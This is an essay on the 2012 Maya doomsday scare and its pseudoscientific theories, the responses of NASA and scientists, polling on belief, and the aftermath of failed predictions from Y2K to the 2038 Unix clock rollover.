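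People could easily move between the New Age and conspiracy-minded branches because both thought the modern age had gone wrong and distrusted official accounts. Whitesides (2015) argues in *2012 Millennialism Becomes Conspiracist Teleology* that the two groups borrowed from each other for this reason. People who hoped for a better age needed to explain what was wrong with this one, and conspiracy theories offered several explanations.

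A book chapter, *Predictions of 2012*, describes a gradual shift that ended with Hollywood's scenes of mass destruction overshadowing the calls for spiritual renewal. But the film *2012* came fairly late. Hoopes thinks the idea caught on widely in 2007, the year Lawrence Joseph's book *Apocalypse 2012* came out. By the time the film reached cinemas in November 2009, NASA had been receiving worried questions for about two years.

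### Four disasters for one date

The Maya inscriptions named no cause of destruction, so writers could attach any cause they liked. The best-known theories predicted a galactic alignment, a collision with the supposed planet Nibiru, a solar storm or a reversal of the poles. David Morrison, a planetary astronomer at NASA, ran a website called "Ask an Astrobiologist" and received messages about these fears. *Doomsday 2012, the Planet Nibiru, and Cosmophobia* (Morrison, 2009) lists what people feared, including the asteroid Apophis, an alignment of Jupiter and Saturn, and the explosion of the star Betelgeuse. Morrison called this fear of the universe "cosmophobia".

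John Major Jenkins, a writer on 2012 inspired by McKenna and Argüelles, argued in a 1998 book that the Maya had picked the winter solstice of 2012 because the Sun would then line up with the centre of the Milky Way. Jenkins expected an opportunity for human improvement, but other writers turned the alignment into a prediction of disaster.

There is a real alignment, but it is spread over decades. The Earth's axis wobbles slowly, so the Sun's position among the stars at the December solstice shifts each year. According to Sinnot, in *When will or did the galactic equator cross the ecliptic*, a reply to a reader of *Sky & Telescope*, the shift is 50.3 arcseconds a year, an arcsecond being 1/3,600 of a degree. The Sun looks about half a degree wide, or 1,800 arcseconds. It therefore takes

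1,800 ÷ 50.3 ≈ 36 years

to move its own width past the galactic equator, the line along the middle of the Milky Way. The astronomer Jean Meeus calculated that the line passed exactly through the solstice point in May 1998. Bad UFOs (2011), a sceptic's blog, therefore dates the whole alignment from 1980 to 2016. By December 2012 the centre of the Sun was about two-fifths of the Sun's width past the line.

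Jenkins accepted the 36-year window and replied that nobody should expect exact forecasts from astronomers who had worked some 2,100 years earlier. That is a fair defence of the Maya, but it gives no reason to worry about 2012 in particular, since any solstice in the window would qualify and the best match had already passed without incident. The line is also modern, as the International Astronomical Union fixed its position in 1959.

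In the more frightening version, the danger came from the black hole at the galaxy's centre, whose gravity would supposedly pull on the Earth. NASA's *2012*, an online explanation, gives the figures needed to check this. The black hole has about four million times the mass of the Sun, but it is 165 quadrillion miles away, and the Sun is only 93 million. Gravity weakens with the square of the distance, so the black hole's pull on the Earth, as a fraction of the Sun's pull, is

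4,000,000 × (93 million ÷ 165 quadrillion)² ≈ 1.3 trillionths.

The solstice makes no difference to this. Over a year the Earth's distance from the black hole changes by about one part in 900 million, and the Earth is nearest to it in the northern summer. On 21 December 2012 the Sun was 6.6 degrees from the black hole in the sky, about 13 times the apparent width of the full moon, so it did not pass in front of it.

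The story of the planet Nibiru began separately from the Maya calendar. In *The Twelfth Planet* (1976), Zecharia Sitchin claimed to have translated Sumerian documents about the planet, which he said orbits the Sun every 3,600 years. Scholars who read Mesopotamian texts know Nibiru as a name in Babylonian astrology, sometimes connected with the god Marduk. Nancy Lieder, who said she received messages from aliens, then warned on her website ZetaTalk that the planet endangered the Earth. Believers first expected the planet in May 2003, moved the date to December 2012, and only later connected it with the Maya calendar.

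Anyone could have checked this theory without a telescope. A body on such a long orbit falls towards the Sun much as a comet does, so its distance at each stage can be calculated. Three years before reaching the Earth, it would be about twelve times as far from the Sun as we are, somewhat beyond Saturn, and a year before, it would be near the orbit of Jupiter. People have watched both planets with the naked eye since antiquity, so a Nibiru of similar size would have been visible from about the time the film came out. Some believers said that it was hidden behind the Sun, but the Earth goes round the Sun every year, so a planet on the far side in June would be high in the night sky by December.

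Believers also cited a real scientific paper from 1984. The satellite IRAS had catalogued about 350,000 sources of infrared light the year before, and the paper described a few that matched nothing known. Rumours of a tenth planet followed, but by 1987 astronomers had identified all but one of these sources as distant galaxies, and the remaining one was a wisp of dust. The many online photographs said to show Nibiru mostly showed lens flare, a false image of the Sun that forms inside the camera. Morrison was surprised that people accepted pictures of an object almost as bright as the Sun while also accepting claims that it was visible only through large telescopes.

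When he told believers that the planet would already be visible if it were real, some answered that it was an invisible star or existed only in the fifth dimension, according to Duray's *The NASA Scientist Who Answers Your 2012 Apocalypse Emails*. Those answers removed the only part of the theory that anybody could test.

That theory was harder to dismiss because solar storms do happen. The Sun's activity rises and falls over about eleven years, and forecasters expected a peak within a year or two of the date. Duray writes that flares affect only radio waves on Earth, but this understates the danger, because a storm in March 1989 cut off Quebec's electricity for hours. The Earth's magnetic field and atmosphere protect people on the ground, so the risk is to power lines and satellites. Peaks also recur every cycle and last a year or more, so there was nothing special about one day in December.

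The pole reversal theory rested on a confusion between the Earth's magnetic poles and its geographic poles. The magnetic poles do change places, about once every 400,000 years on average according to Morrison, and as far as anyone knows this does no harm to living things. A reversal takes thousands of years, so it cannot happen in a single day. Disaster websites claimed that the planet itself would turn over, or that its crust would swing round the core within days. A spinning body keeps turning the same way unless something outside it applies a twisting force, and nothing near the Earth could apply one nearly large enough. Continents do drift relative to the poles, but Antarctica took hundreds of millions of years to move from the equator to its present position.

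Whitesides and Hoopes traced how one predicted pole shift came to be linked to 2012. In the 1994 edition of a book by the New Age author Bob Frissell, the shift and other upheavals are due between 1998 and about 2000. In the 2002 reprint, the same sentence dates them "between now and 2012".

People who met these theories separately could mistake them for independent warnings that agreed. Much of the agreement came from authors moving their dates, as Frissell and the promoters of Nibiru did, and as Terence McKenna had done before them. Some of Morrison's younger correspondents told him that the number of websites about 2012 showed the claims were accurate, but a website that repeats another adds no evidence.

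### From websites to cinemas

Larsen thinks the internet explains why the fear spread so fast and so far. In the nineteenth century the preacher William Miller needed printing presses to spread his prediction of the end of the world, and his readers had to share his language. By 2008 a frightened teenager could pass on a video about Nibiru in seconds, and nobody had to check it first.

Publishers followed the websites. NASA's *Nibiru and Doomsday 2012* (2009) reported that Amazon listed more than 175 books on the 2012 doomsday that June. Hoopes later counted over a thousand books on 2012, and by February 2012 he and Whitesides counted over two thousand, of which only four were full studies by academic scholars. The later counts include hopeful books as well as frightening ones, so they do not measure the growth in doomsday books alone. But 2012 books had clearly become a business. Bear &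 Company, Argüelles's publisher, had issued more than thirty, and North Atlantic Books, which had turned down *The Mayan Factor* in 1985, had issued more than twenty.

Cable channels reached people who were not looking for the subject. Larsen complains that the History Channel mass-produced programmes on topics such as Nostradamus that looked like documentaries. Morrison, who had no figures, guessed that a tenth of what the Discovery and History channels showed was about aliens, zombies, the end of the world and the like. Television mattered, since 35 per cent of Americans named it as their main source of information about science and technology, the same share that named the internet.

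Sony's advertising for *2012* combined all these channels. The trailer showed a tidal wave breaking over the Himalayas, suggested that governments would not prepare people for the end of the world, and closed by advising viewers to search for "2012" on Google. /Film's *2012 Viral* reports that when one viewer did so, the top result was a paid link to the Institute for Human Continuity, a Sony invention that offered to help people prepare "Because Your Government Won't". The institute's website invited visitors to enter a lottery for a place among the survivors, and it accepted an entry that one of Morrison's colleagues made for her cat. The site also claimed that scientists had put the chance of the world's destruction in 2012 at 94 per cent.

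ClickZ's *Case Study*, written for people in advertising, describes the campaign as an interesting mix of new and proven methods. The astronomer Phil Plait received many emails about a television advertisement for the institute. In Bad Astronomy's *Disastrous commercial* (2009), he wrote that many viewers understood the advertisement was fiction and many did not.

Sony's publicity director told The Independent that the logos and copyright line made the website's connection with a film "very clear". The newspaper's article, *Relax, the end isn't nigh*, reported that the only clues were a link to the film's official site and some small print about copyright. The connection was probably clear to most visitors but not to the anxious ones, who were the ones likely to be harmed.

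The film's advertising may have done more harm by telling people to search than by inventing the fake institute. Below the paid link, the results included hundreds of sites written by people who believed what they wrote, so a viewer who saw through the advertisement could still find apparent confirmation. Morrison heard from people involved that the script had been an ordinary disaster story until somebody suggested adding the 2012 date. If so, the film used an existing fear as a selling point, and its advertising then sent viewers to the sites that promoted that fear.

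### NASA's answers

Morrison received his first questions about 2012 in 2007 or 2008 and later said that answering them was a mistake. In October 2009, a month before the film opened, he told the Los Angeles Times (*Scientists try to calm '2012' hysteria*) that the questions had increased from one a week to a dozen a day.

He received more than 5,000 questions, though people often credit him with answering that many. WAMC's *As Dec 21 draws nigh the facts about doomsday* (2012), which accompanied a radio interview that November, gives that total and says a little over 400 answers were posted on the website. He also replied to some people privately. Three weeks later, UPI (2012) quoted him as having had "a little over 2,000 emails", 200 of them in one weekend. The higher figure fits the other evidence better. He already had nearly a thousand questions in June 2009, and Duray found he was getting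 about 50 a week in 2012, or about 2,600 a year at that rate.

Most correspondents were strangers who gave only an email address, and some may have been joking or selling books. Others were plainly terrified, including a child about to start seventh grade who wrote of crying every day and being unable to eat or sleep. A teacher reported that two sets of parents had said they would kill their families before the date. Morrison called the teacher to make sure the report was not a prank, and she then contacted child protection services.

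At first most astronomers ignored the 2012 fear, as they usually thought such ideas beneath them. Some changed their minds because of what had happened in 1997, when 39 members of the Heaven's Gate cult killed themselves in the hope of reaching an alien spacecraft rumoured to be travelling with Comet Hale-Bopp. From 2009 the Astronomical Society of the Pacific urged its members to speak out, and a group of amateur astronomers and engineers set up 2012hoax.org, which had more than 20,000 visitors on 16 December 2012. NASA released a video explaining "Why the world didn't end yesterday" about ten days before the supposed end.

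Larsen, who took part in this campaign, calls it probably the largest that scientists have ever run against a pseudoscience. It is hard to establish whether it calmed people. Her evidence is that many people visited the websites and wrote to Morrison, which shows that they wanted reliable information but not what they believed after reading it.

Morrison was less confident, and sometimes wondered whether his public answers had fuelled a debate that should not have existed. Believers cut the NASA logo off the start of his videos and reused the footage in their own, under titles announcing that NASA had confirmed Nibiru. One of his videos drew more than 6,000 comments, many of them abusive. Telling people that he had a Harvard doctorate and worked for NASA would only make those who suspected a government cover-up trust him less.

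His doubts apply more to the videos than to the letters. People who wrote to NASA had already heard of the doomsday, so a private reply could not introduce the fear, and at worst they ignored it. A video or press interview could reach people who had never heard of Nibiru, though its effect was probably small beside that of a heavily advertised film. In December 2012 Morrison said in Scientific American's *The End is Nigh! Time to Go Shopping* that most of the media had not noticed NASA's years of answers. Questions kept arriving as NASA published more, but the approaching date and the film could explain that. Nobody compared people who had seen a rebuttal with similar people who had not, so this is a guess, but the letters probably helped some frightened children and the videos probably changed few believers' minds.

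### What the Ipsos poll measured

The only large international measurement of belief is a poll that Ipsos ran for Reuters between 6 and 20 March 2012. Ipsos questioned 16,262 people aged 64 or younger online in 21 countries, about 1,000 in most countries and at least 500 in ten. It weighted the answers to match each country's census.

Ten per cent agreed that the Maya calendar, "which some say 'ends' in 2012, marks the end of the world", and eight per cent that they had felt "anxiety or fear because the world is going to end in 2012". The table gives percentages for some of the countries. A dash means the release has no figure.

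| Country | Calendar marks the end | Felt anxiety or fear |
|---|---|---|
| All 21 | 10 | 8 |
| China | 20 | 12 |
| Russia | 13 | 14 |
| Turkey | 13 | 11 |
| Japan | 13 | 11 |
| Mexico | 13 | – |
| Poland | 12 | 13 |
| United States | 12 | – |
| Australia | 9 | 5 |
| Great Britain | 7 | 4 |
| Germany | 4 | 5 |

Newspapers took the first column as the share of people who thought the world was about to end. *The Age* reported that one in ten Australians believed this, which made the statistician Scott Ewing suspicious enough to ask Ipsos for details. In *We're all going to die, but is it statistically significant?*, Ewing (2012) points out that the poll's statement is ambiguous. Somebody who agreed with it might think the world would end that year, or only that the Maya had thought so.

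Ipsos had also asked a clearer question. Ipsos' *Mayan Prophecy* (2012) slides list a fourth statement, that the world would come to an end during 2012, but give no results for it. Ipsos told Ewing that agreement with it was three points lower, both in Australia and worldwide, which puts the worldwide figure at about 7 per cent. The company had left the result out for brevity and considered the difference to be within the margin of error.

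That reasoning is wrong for the worldwide figure. In a random sample of 16,262 people, the margin for a share near 10 per cent is

1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 16,262) ≈ 0.005,

or half a percentage point. The gap is six times as large, and the same people answered both questions. An online panel is not a random sample, so the true uncertainty is bigger, but that is a reason to trust none of the figures to within a few points. Ewing concludes that at least a third of the Australians who agreed with the calendar statement had misunderstood it. "Misunderstood" may be too strong, since some people probably agreed loosely with a statement they had not thought about much. Only 2 per cent worldwide agreed strongly.

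The statement about anxiety has a different fault, in that it assumes the world will end. A person who was uneasy about the rumours but doubted them could not answer accurately. This may be why slightly more people in Russia and Germany appear to have feared the end than expected it, though the differences are too small to be sure.

Country comparisons are a little more informative, since the question was the same everywhere before translation. In Indonesia, 19 per cent expected the world to end in their lifetime, one of the higher shares, but only 4 per cent agreed that the Maya calendar marked its end. Morrison noticed that Muslims who wrote to him often rejected the date because the Koran teaches that nobody can know when the end will come. That might explain Indonesia's 4 per cent, but Turkey, also mostly Muslim, was near the top for both beliefs. China's 20 per cent comes from internet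 users, who were a minority of its population in 2012.

The poll suggests that in the spring of 2012 about one internet user in fourteen would agree that the world was going to end that year, and that far fewer held the belief firmly. It cannot show whether fear rose in December.

### What people did, place by place

China has the best-documented response because the police made arrests. They targeted the Church of Almighty God, also called Eastern Lightning, an illegal group whose members believe that Jesus has returned as a Chinese woman. Eisenman (2013) writes in *China Reform Monitor* that the group took up the Maya date soon after the film *2012* filled Chinese cinemas. Osnos (2012) quotes one of its pamphlets in *What's with the Chinese Mayan-Doomsday Cult?*, in which the group said that half the world's good people and all its evil ones would die on 21 December, and that only those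 who joined would be saved.

The number of reported arrests rose quickly. The Christian Science Monitor's *Doomsday crackdown* reported more than 500, South China Morning Post's *China arrests 1,000 doomsday 'cult' members* reported nearly 1,000 on the eve of the date, and China Daily's *Beijing cracks down on doomsday cult* (2012) reported at least 1,300 the day after it. All the figures came from state media or officials. The police had a reason to act besides the rumours, since the group called the Communist Party the "Great Red Dragon" and urged its followers to slay it. Police arrested at least 300 people in each of two poor provinces, Qinghai and Guizhou, and 17 in Beijing.

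The crackdown apparently followed an attack in which a man with a knife wounded 23 children at a school. Officials said doomsday predictions might have influenced him. The attack is certain, but the claim about his motive came from officials while the government was campaigning against people who spread such predictions.

Ordinary shoppers in China bought candles because the popular rumour there was of three days of darkness and a collapse of the electricity supply, rather than the end of the world, Jacobs (2012) reported in The New York Times. Shops across the country reported panic buying, and a man who had built a bunker in the mountains near Lhasa was charging $8,000 for entry. Jacobs also wrote that nobody could gauge how many people believed any of it. Some stories are about individuals, such as a carpenter who spent his family's savings on food and wine before the date, according to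 a news report that Larsen repeats.

The evidence from Russia is thinner. The press reported panics, including one in a factory town near Moscow where people were said to have emptied a supermarket of matches, candles and food. The emergencies minister's announcement that the world would not end in December is on record, and it shows that officials were worried about the rumours. We don't know how many people shared the fear, and the joke survival kits from Tomsk suggest that some enjoyed it.

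Bugarach, the French village that was supposed to survive, is the clearest case of a feared crowd that did not come. In December 2010 a British newspaper described the village as "plagued by visitors", and Whitesides and Hoopes repeated the claim that believers had arrived in large numbers. The mayor asked for military support, and a French agency that monitors extremist groups warned of mass suicides. The authorities limited access to the mountain on the day, but the streets were already empty before then.

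In Michigan, more than thirty schools in two counties closed for the last two days before the Christmas holiday because of rumours among pupils of violence on 21 December, a date that came from the Maya calendar scare. The closures are well documented, but officials did not fear the end of the world. Most of the alarm came from the shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut, where a gunman had killed twenty children on 14 December.

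Reports of suicide need the most care. By early December 2012 the blog Savage Minds had mentioned at least one, based on press reports, but even a careful inquest can rarely attribute a death to a single fear. Two teenagers wrote to Morrison that they were thinking of ending their lives so as not to see the world end. Their letters show real distress, but he had no way of learning what became of them. In October, according to a British tabloid, police in Brazil raided a doomsday group whose members were supposedly minutes away from killing themselves together. The raid may have saved lives, or the group may only have met to pray, and the tabloid's story is weak evidence for either. No mass suicide took place anywhere on the predicted date.

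### 21 December at the Maya sites

The solstice came at about 11:11 Universal Time, or 5:11 in the morning in Yucatán and Guatemala, before the Sun rose on the thousands of people waiting at Chichen Itza. There were celebrations in Mexico, Guatemala, Belize, Honduras and El Salvador. Most visitors came for a festival or a ceremony, and probably few of them expected a planet to hit the Earth.

Visitors in the crowd at Tikal climbed Temple II, which was forbidden, and damaged the ancient stonework. The news agency AFP called the damage irreparable in its headline, while Larsen, who cites the story, writes only of unspecified damage. She jokes that the temple and some gullible people's bank accounts seem to have been the only casualties. If the man who attacked schoolchildren in China really did act because of the date, those children were casualties too, and Larsen mentions them later in the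 same essay.

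## What happened to the fears after the dates passed

The Maya prediction had plainly failed once its date passed. After the quiet start to 2000, people could still argue about the repairs, and Americans have since changed their minds about them.

### How a repair became a joke

At the time, most Americans thought the Y2K warnings were justified. Four days before the rollover, 59 per cent called them a necessary precaution and 38 per cent an overreaction, according to Gallup's *Public Skepticism About Extent of Y2K Computer Problems Proves Accurate*. On 2 January 2000, CBS News asked why there had been so few problems. Sixty-three per cent credited the time and effort spent on repairs, and 32 per cent said the problems had never been serious. In January 2024, YouGov offered Americans aged 30 and over a similar choice. Fourteen per cent called Y2K a serious problem that was "effectively managed",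 while 68 per cent called it an exaggerated one that "wasted time and resources".

Some of this reversal comes from the wording. YouGov's second answer joins two opinions, so people who thought the fault was real but the publicity excessive had no answer that fitted. The wording probably does not explain all of the reversal, because even if all of the 18 per cent who were unsure had credited the repairs, the total would still be 32 per cent, half of what CBS found.

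People easily forget successful repairs, and firms hid failed ones. A reader responding to Scientific American's *The Glitch That Didn't Steal New Year's* described minor failures in a financial firm's programs that began several days before 1 January. The reader expected firms not to report such failures publicly, because they feared lawsuits and did not want to admit they had missed something after spending so much. One letter is weak evidence, but it fits the surveys of British and French firms.

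Governments had produced no real verdict on the Y2K spending. In 2009 Slate attributed this to embarrassment, writing that people who had worried about the bug were more eager to distance themselves from it than to learn what had gone right. Uenuma (2019) wrote in *20 Years Later, the Y2K bug seems like a joke* that the bug had "morphed into a punch line", and The Conversation published an article for readers who thought it was a hoax. In Gulf Times, someone who had worked nights and weekends on the repairs was angry at people who took the repairs' success as proof that there had been no threat, but conceded that some suppliers had sold unnecessary upgrades.

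Accusations that Y2K was a hoax began on the morning of January 1, 2000. In *Jan 1, 2000 Assessment of the Y2K Situation* (2000), the consultant Ed Yourdon reported that some of his overnight emails asked whether he would admit that Y2K had been a scam. He answered that the swindlers would have had to talk hard-nosed executives and governments out of roughly $100 billion. He denied being one of them, writing, "No, I'm not that clever." This is a good reply to the charge of fraud but not to the charge of overspending, since honest managers could have overspent because they were afraid of being blamed.

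YouGov's respondents were more likely to approve than disapprove of how companies and the government had handled the Year 2000 problem, even though most thought resources had been wasted.

### What the Y2K forecasters said afterwards

Edward Yardeni, the economist who had predicted a recession, said in a conference call on 3 January that he would concede he was wrong if the next few days went smoothly, IndustryWeek reported. He did so that month, according to *Ed Yardeni*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Cliffipedia.

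Yourdon took longer, and on 1 January he still thought it too early to say that anyone had exaggerated the software problem. He said that auditors who checked repaired programs typically found 100 to 1,000 remaining date errors per million lines of code, and rated 30 to 40 per cent of them moderate to serious. On those figures, a company with ten million lines would have entered the new year with 300 to 4,000 moderate to serious errors. Companies of that size opened on Monday with their systems mostly working, so either the auditors had rated the errors too severely or most of the errors were in code that seldom ran.

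He also named the days when hidden faults might appear, including the first payroll run on 7 January, the leap day and the end of the first quarter. On 2 January he wrote in an online forum that people might still be eating their stored tuna later that year. But the days he had named passed, and *Y2K Worrywarts Look Back* (Glasner, 2000) quotes an essay in which he wrote, "I was wrong about Y2K". He thought he had misjudged the likelihood that enough repairs would be finished in time, but had still been right about the potential size of the problem. That distinction is convenient for him, and the small firms that had repaired nothing had little trouble, which counts against his claim about the problem's potential size.

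Norvig notes that Yourdon's predictions had failed before. An earlier book of his had made predictions about the decline of American programming that did not come true, and in 1997 he published another saying that the work was staying in the United States. A column in Communications of the ACM suggests why a consultant might make such mistakes honestly. Clients call in a famous expert only when a project is in serious trouble, so after some years the expert believes that most projects are like that. This sampling bias would mislead even an expert with no interest in selling books.

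The writers with religious audiences conceded less at first. WORLD's *'Feeling a little let down'* reports that Michael Hyatt, a Christian publisher with bestselling books on Y2K, told his online readers that they were probably feeling "a little let down", but that things were far from over. Christianity Today reported that he was warning of both an acute and a chronic threat. On 3 January, Gary North, who had predicted general collapse, was still worrying about supply chains and corrupted data.

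Accounts of what North did next differ slightly. Glasner writes that North admitted in January to having been somewhat off the mark and kept his old essays online for historical purposes. Cimino (2000), in *Millennialists delayed but not defeated*, writes that North took down his forecasts of a return to nineteenth-century life but kept publishing a regular report of computer glitches. Both accounts could be true if he removed only some pages.

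The Year 2000 Institute moved on to new dates. It warned that the switch to the euro would bring computer disaster, and that on 8 September 2001 the clock would "roll over" on millions of Unix systems. Unix computers count the seconds since the start of 1970, and that evening, American time, the count went from 999,999,999 to 1,000,000,000. Programs that sorted the number as text could put it in the wrong place, since 1 comes before 9. But the clock did not roll over, because it had more than half its range left.

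Ordinary believers left fewer records. One of them, who used the name merek, posted a message on 2 January (merek, 2000, in *On This Day Pre-Y2K*). After three years of lecturing friends and sleeping badly, merek felt like a prisoner pardoned on death row. Only a brother had made fun of the warnings. Merek still saw value in the preparations, which included two organic gardens, a solar system that cut the electricity bill by 60 per cent, and $2,000 worth of food that would last five years.

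### What the 2012 promoters did

Terence McKenna and José Argüelles, two of the people who had done most to promote 2012, died before the date arrived, McKenna in 2000 and Argüelles in March 2011, so neither had to explain why it passed uneventfully. Argüelles's followers were already looking forward to a "galactic synchronization" in July 2013 and saw December 2012 as only a stage on the way to it.

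People who expected a change of consciousness could say it had begun, and no observation could disprove it. In Bolivia, President Evo Morales marked the solstice on an island in Lake Titicaca by announcing a new era.

Nibiru's supporters had already explained away one failed date. When the planet did not appear in May 2003, Nancy Lieder called the date a "white lie" meant to fool the establishment. She then refused to give the real one, saying that governments would use it to trap people in cities. Believers who accepted this explanation had no way to find out that it was wrong. Lieder continued to warn of the planet after 2012, though many lesser promoters dropped the subject. No pollster seems to have asked the people Ipsos had counted as believers what they thought a year later.

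### When Prophecy Fails

The usual account of what believers do after a prediction fails comes from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. It describes a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife who believed that extraterrestrials sent her messages. She announced that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. The psychologists and their paid observers joined the group, pretending to believe.

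Festinger and his colleagues expected a failed prediction to make committed believers preach harder if five conditions held. The believers had to be deeply convinced, and to have done something for the belief that was hard to undo, such as giving up a job. The prediction had to be specific enough to fail, and it had to fail undeniably. Each believer also needed the support of others. Such a person holds two conflicting thoughts, "I gave up everything for this" and "it did not happen", and Festinger called the resulting discomfort cognitive dissonance. Abandoning the belief would end the discomfort but make the sacrifice pointless. Winning converts makes the belief feel truer because more people share it.

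In the book, events go as the theory predicts. The group is secretive before the date and turns most reporters away. In the early hours of 21 December, Martin receives a message that the group has spread so much light that the flood has been cancelled, and the members start calling newspapers.

Researchers who looked for the same pattern elsewhere mostly did not find it. Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden reported in 1962 that a Pentecostal group did not start preaching after its predicted apocalypse did not come. In 1983 Robert Balch and his colleagues found that a failed date had left a Baha'i group smaller and less enthusiastic. Two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses found that failed prophecies reduced their preaching. Scholars of religion nevertheless kept a weaker version of the claim, that religious groups usually survive a failed prophecy.

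Thomas Kelly, an independent scholar, has attacked both versions. He argued in an earlier article, "Failed prophecies are fatal", that historians mostly study groups that lasted long enough to be noticed. If 100 groups name a date and only ten survive it, a historian who finds nine of the groups that survived and three of those that did not will calculate a survival rate of 75 per cent instead of 10. Kelly also rechecked five groups that one influential review had cited as survivors. Two had broken up immediately, one had lost many members, and he could not establish the fate of another.

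Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, then used Festinger's newly unsealed papers to check the original case. The group had been preaching for months before the date. From April 1954, Martin's messages told her to spread the news. Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of her chief followers, wrote to more than fifty editors and publishers. According to *When Prophecy Fails*, apparently none of them printed the announcement, but Kelly found it in a September 1954 magazine. In their notes for 19 December, the researchers wrote that the recruiting almost seemed organised.

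The book also describes similar events differently. A cemetery-plot salesman who called in early December heard more than an hour of doctrine, and the book places this in a period of little recruiting. An air force sergeant heard an hour and a half of it on 18 December, after the saucers had failed to arrive at a predicted time, and the book presents this as a good example of the group's new zeal.

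Riecken's actions were even more damaging. The group believed he had a special spiritual rank and called him Brother Henry. When the saucers failed to come, Martin offered an explanation, and Riecken mocked it and walked out of the house. Laughead followed him. Riecken asked for help with his doubts, and Laughead gave a speech about how he himself could not afford to doubt. Riecken went back in and announced that his own doubts had gone. Martin brightened, and only then wrote the message about the cancelled flood. Nobody can know what she would have written if Riecken had stayed out of it, so the episode is poor evidence for any theory of how believers behave when left alone.

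Kelly goes further and says that Martin recanted. In 1955 Martin told the editor of a UFO magazine that she had not really expected the saucers to pick her up physically, and two dozen later volumes of her teachings contain no defense of the prediction. This omission is good evidence that she had dropped the prophecy. Her remark to the editor is less clear evidence, because people also claim never to have believed something to escape embarrassment, as dissonance theory would lead us to expect. Kelly found no formal recantation by the Laugheads. All three gave up the date but kept the beliefs that had made it plausible, and they went on studying messages from aliens.

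Not everyone thinks Kelly has overturned the older account, according to a passage from The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* quoted in the blogger SocraticGadfly's *Did Leon Festinger commit some sort of research fraud?* (2025). The podcast Decoding the Gurus advised listeners to stay tentative. The general theory of cognitive dissonance also rests on laboratory experiments, which Kelly's findings about one group do not affect. But the claim that a failed prediction makes believers preach harder has lost its main example, and it already had few others.

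The Y2K forecasters are a fair test of the idea that believers preach harder after a prediction fails. Yourdon had moved house because of his belief, had published it, and had a forum full of supporters. He held out for a time but did not preach harder, and within five months he said he had been wrong. In 2000 the Southern Poverty Law Center, which monitors American extremists, reported that experts expected such groups to fix on new dates. That prediction was more accurate, at least for a minority.

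### What the end of the world is worth

In *The economics of faith*, the economists Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2016) measured such a belief before its date. Harold Camping, who ran the Christian network Family Radio, had predicted that God would take believers up to heaven on 21 May 2011. Shortly before that day, the economists offered some of his followers a choice between $5 immediately and a larger sum, up to $500, in four weeks. The economists offered the same choices to Seventh-day Adventists, who also expect Christ's return but had set no date.

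Nearly all of Camping's followers took the $5 instead of waiting for a larger payment, no matter how large it was. The Adventists were generally willing to wait if the later payment was large enough, which suggests that the offer was believable.

The choice puts a number on the belief. If p is the probability that the world ends first, and money is then useless, the later payment is worth (1 − p) × $500. Preferring $5 means that

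(1 − p) × 500 < 5, so p > 0.99.

Even for somebody who values money in four weeks at half its amount, the threshold is 98 per cent. A follower might have taken the $5 to look loyal, but anyone with real doubts would have expected to lose a lot of money by doing so. The groups were small, with about two dozen of Camping's followers, and the experiment included only people committed enough to attend his events. It shows that some people sincerely held such beliefs, but not how many. Nobody ran a similar experiment for the Maya date, and people could agree with a pollster's statement about it without giving up any money.

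Camping had already been wrong in 1994. After 21 May passed, he announced that a spiritual judgement had taken place and that the physical end would follow on 21 October. That day passed too, and in March 2012 he wrote to his supporters that his prediction had been incorrect and sinful, and that he would set no more dates.

### New dates

The Nibiru fear returned in 2017. David Meade, an American writer on prophecy, connected the planet with 23 September, when the Sun, the Moon and several planets would be arranged around the constellation Virgo rather like the woman clothed with the sun in the Book of Revelation. The arrangement was real, but the astronomer Christopher Graney found four similar ones in the previous thousand years. NASA repeated that the planet did not exist. When nothing happened, Meade pointed to October.

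Japan's scare of July 2025 had measurable effects. In 1999 the manga artist Ryo Tatsuki published a collection of her dreams whose cover mentioned a great disaster in March 2011. The book became famous after the earthquake and tsunami of that month, and a new edition in 2021 predicted a worse disaster in July 2025. Online versions of the prediction settled on 5 July. The head of Japan's Meteorological Agency called the rumour a hoax, since nobody can predict the day of an earthquake, and Tatsuki said she was not a prophet.

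The rumour spread especially widely in Hong Kong, where Greater Bay Airlines is based. The airline reduced its flights to two Japanese cities. The Japan National Tourism Organization's monthly arrival figures can be compared with those from the year before.

| 2025 | Visitors from Hong Kong | Change on 2024 | Change, all countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 193,100 | −11.2% | +21.5% |
| June | 166,800 | −33.4% | +7.6% |
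| July | 176,000 | −36.9% | +4.4% |

In June and July together, about 187,000 fewer people came from Hong Kong than in the same months of 2024. Some may have stayed away for other reasons, but arrivals from Hong Kong fell by a third while total arrivals rose. That is hard to explain without the rumour, and the tourism organisation mentioned it.

These figures could arise without a third of Hong Kong's travellers believing the prophecy, because someone who can go to Seoul for the same price gives up very little by avoiding Japan. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance that the prophecy is true, or a worried mother, may be enough to change their plans. Camping's followers, by contrast, turned down $500, which required near certainty. Weak beliefs can therefore have large effects when precautions require little sacrifice, as with the stockpiling before Y2K.

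The predicted disaster did not happen on 5 July. On 30 July a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Kamchatka, in Russia, led the Japanese authorities to advise nearly two million people to move away from the coast. The largest wave in Japan was a little over a metre high, whereas the rumoured wave was three times as high as in 2011. People who remembered only that the prediction mentioned a tsunami in July could still believe it had come true.

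### The clock that runs out in 2038

The next computer rollover has a better claim to attention than any of these dates. Many programs store the Unix count of seconds in 32 bits, of which one shows whether the number is positive or negative. The other 31 can count up to

2³¹ − 1 = 2,147,483,647.

The count reaches that number at 03:14:07 Universal Time on 19 January 2038. One second later the addition carries into the sign bit, and the number becomes −2,147,483,648. A program that reads this as seconds before 1970 gets 20:45:52 on 13 December 1901. The results would resemble those of Y2K, with negative ages, expired certificates and records in the wrong order.

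The lasting repair is to store the count in 64 bits, which is enough for about 292 billion years. Most new computers and phones already do this. Older 32-bit systems are harder to repair because, as with expanding two-digit years, everything that exchanges the number has to change together.

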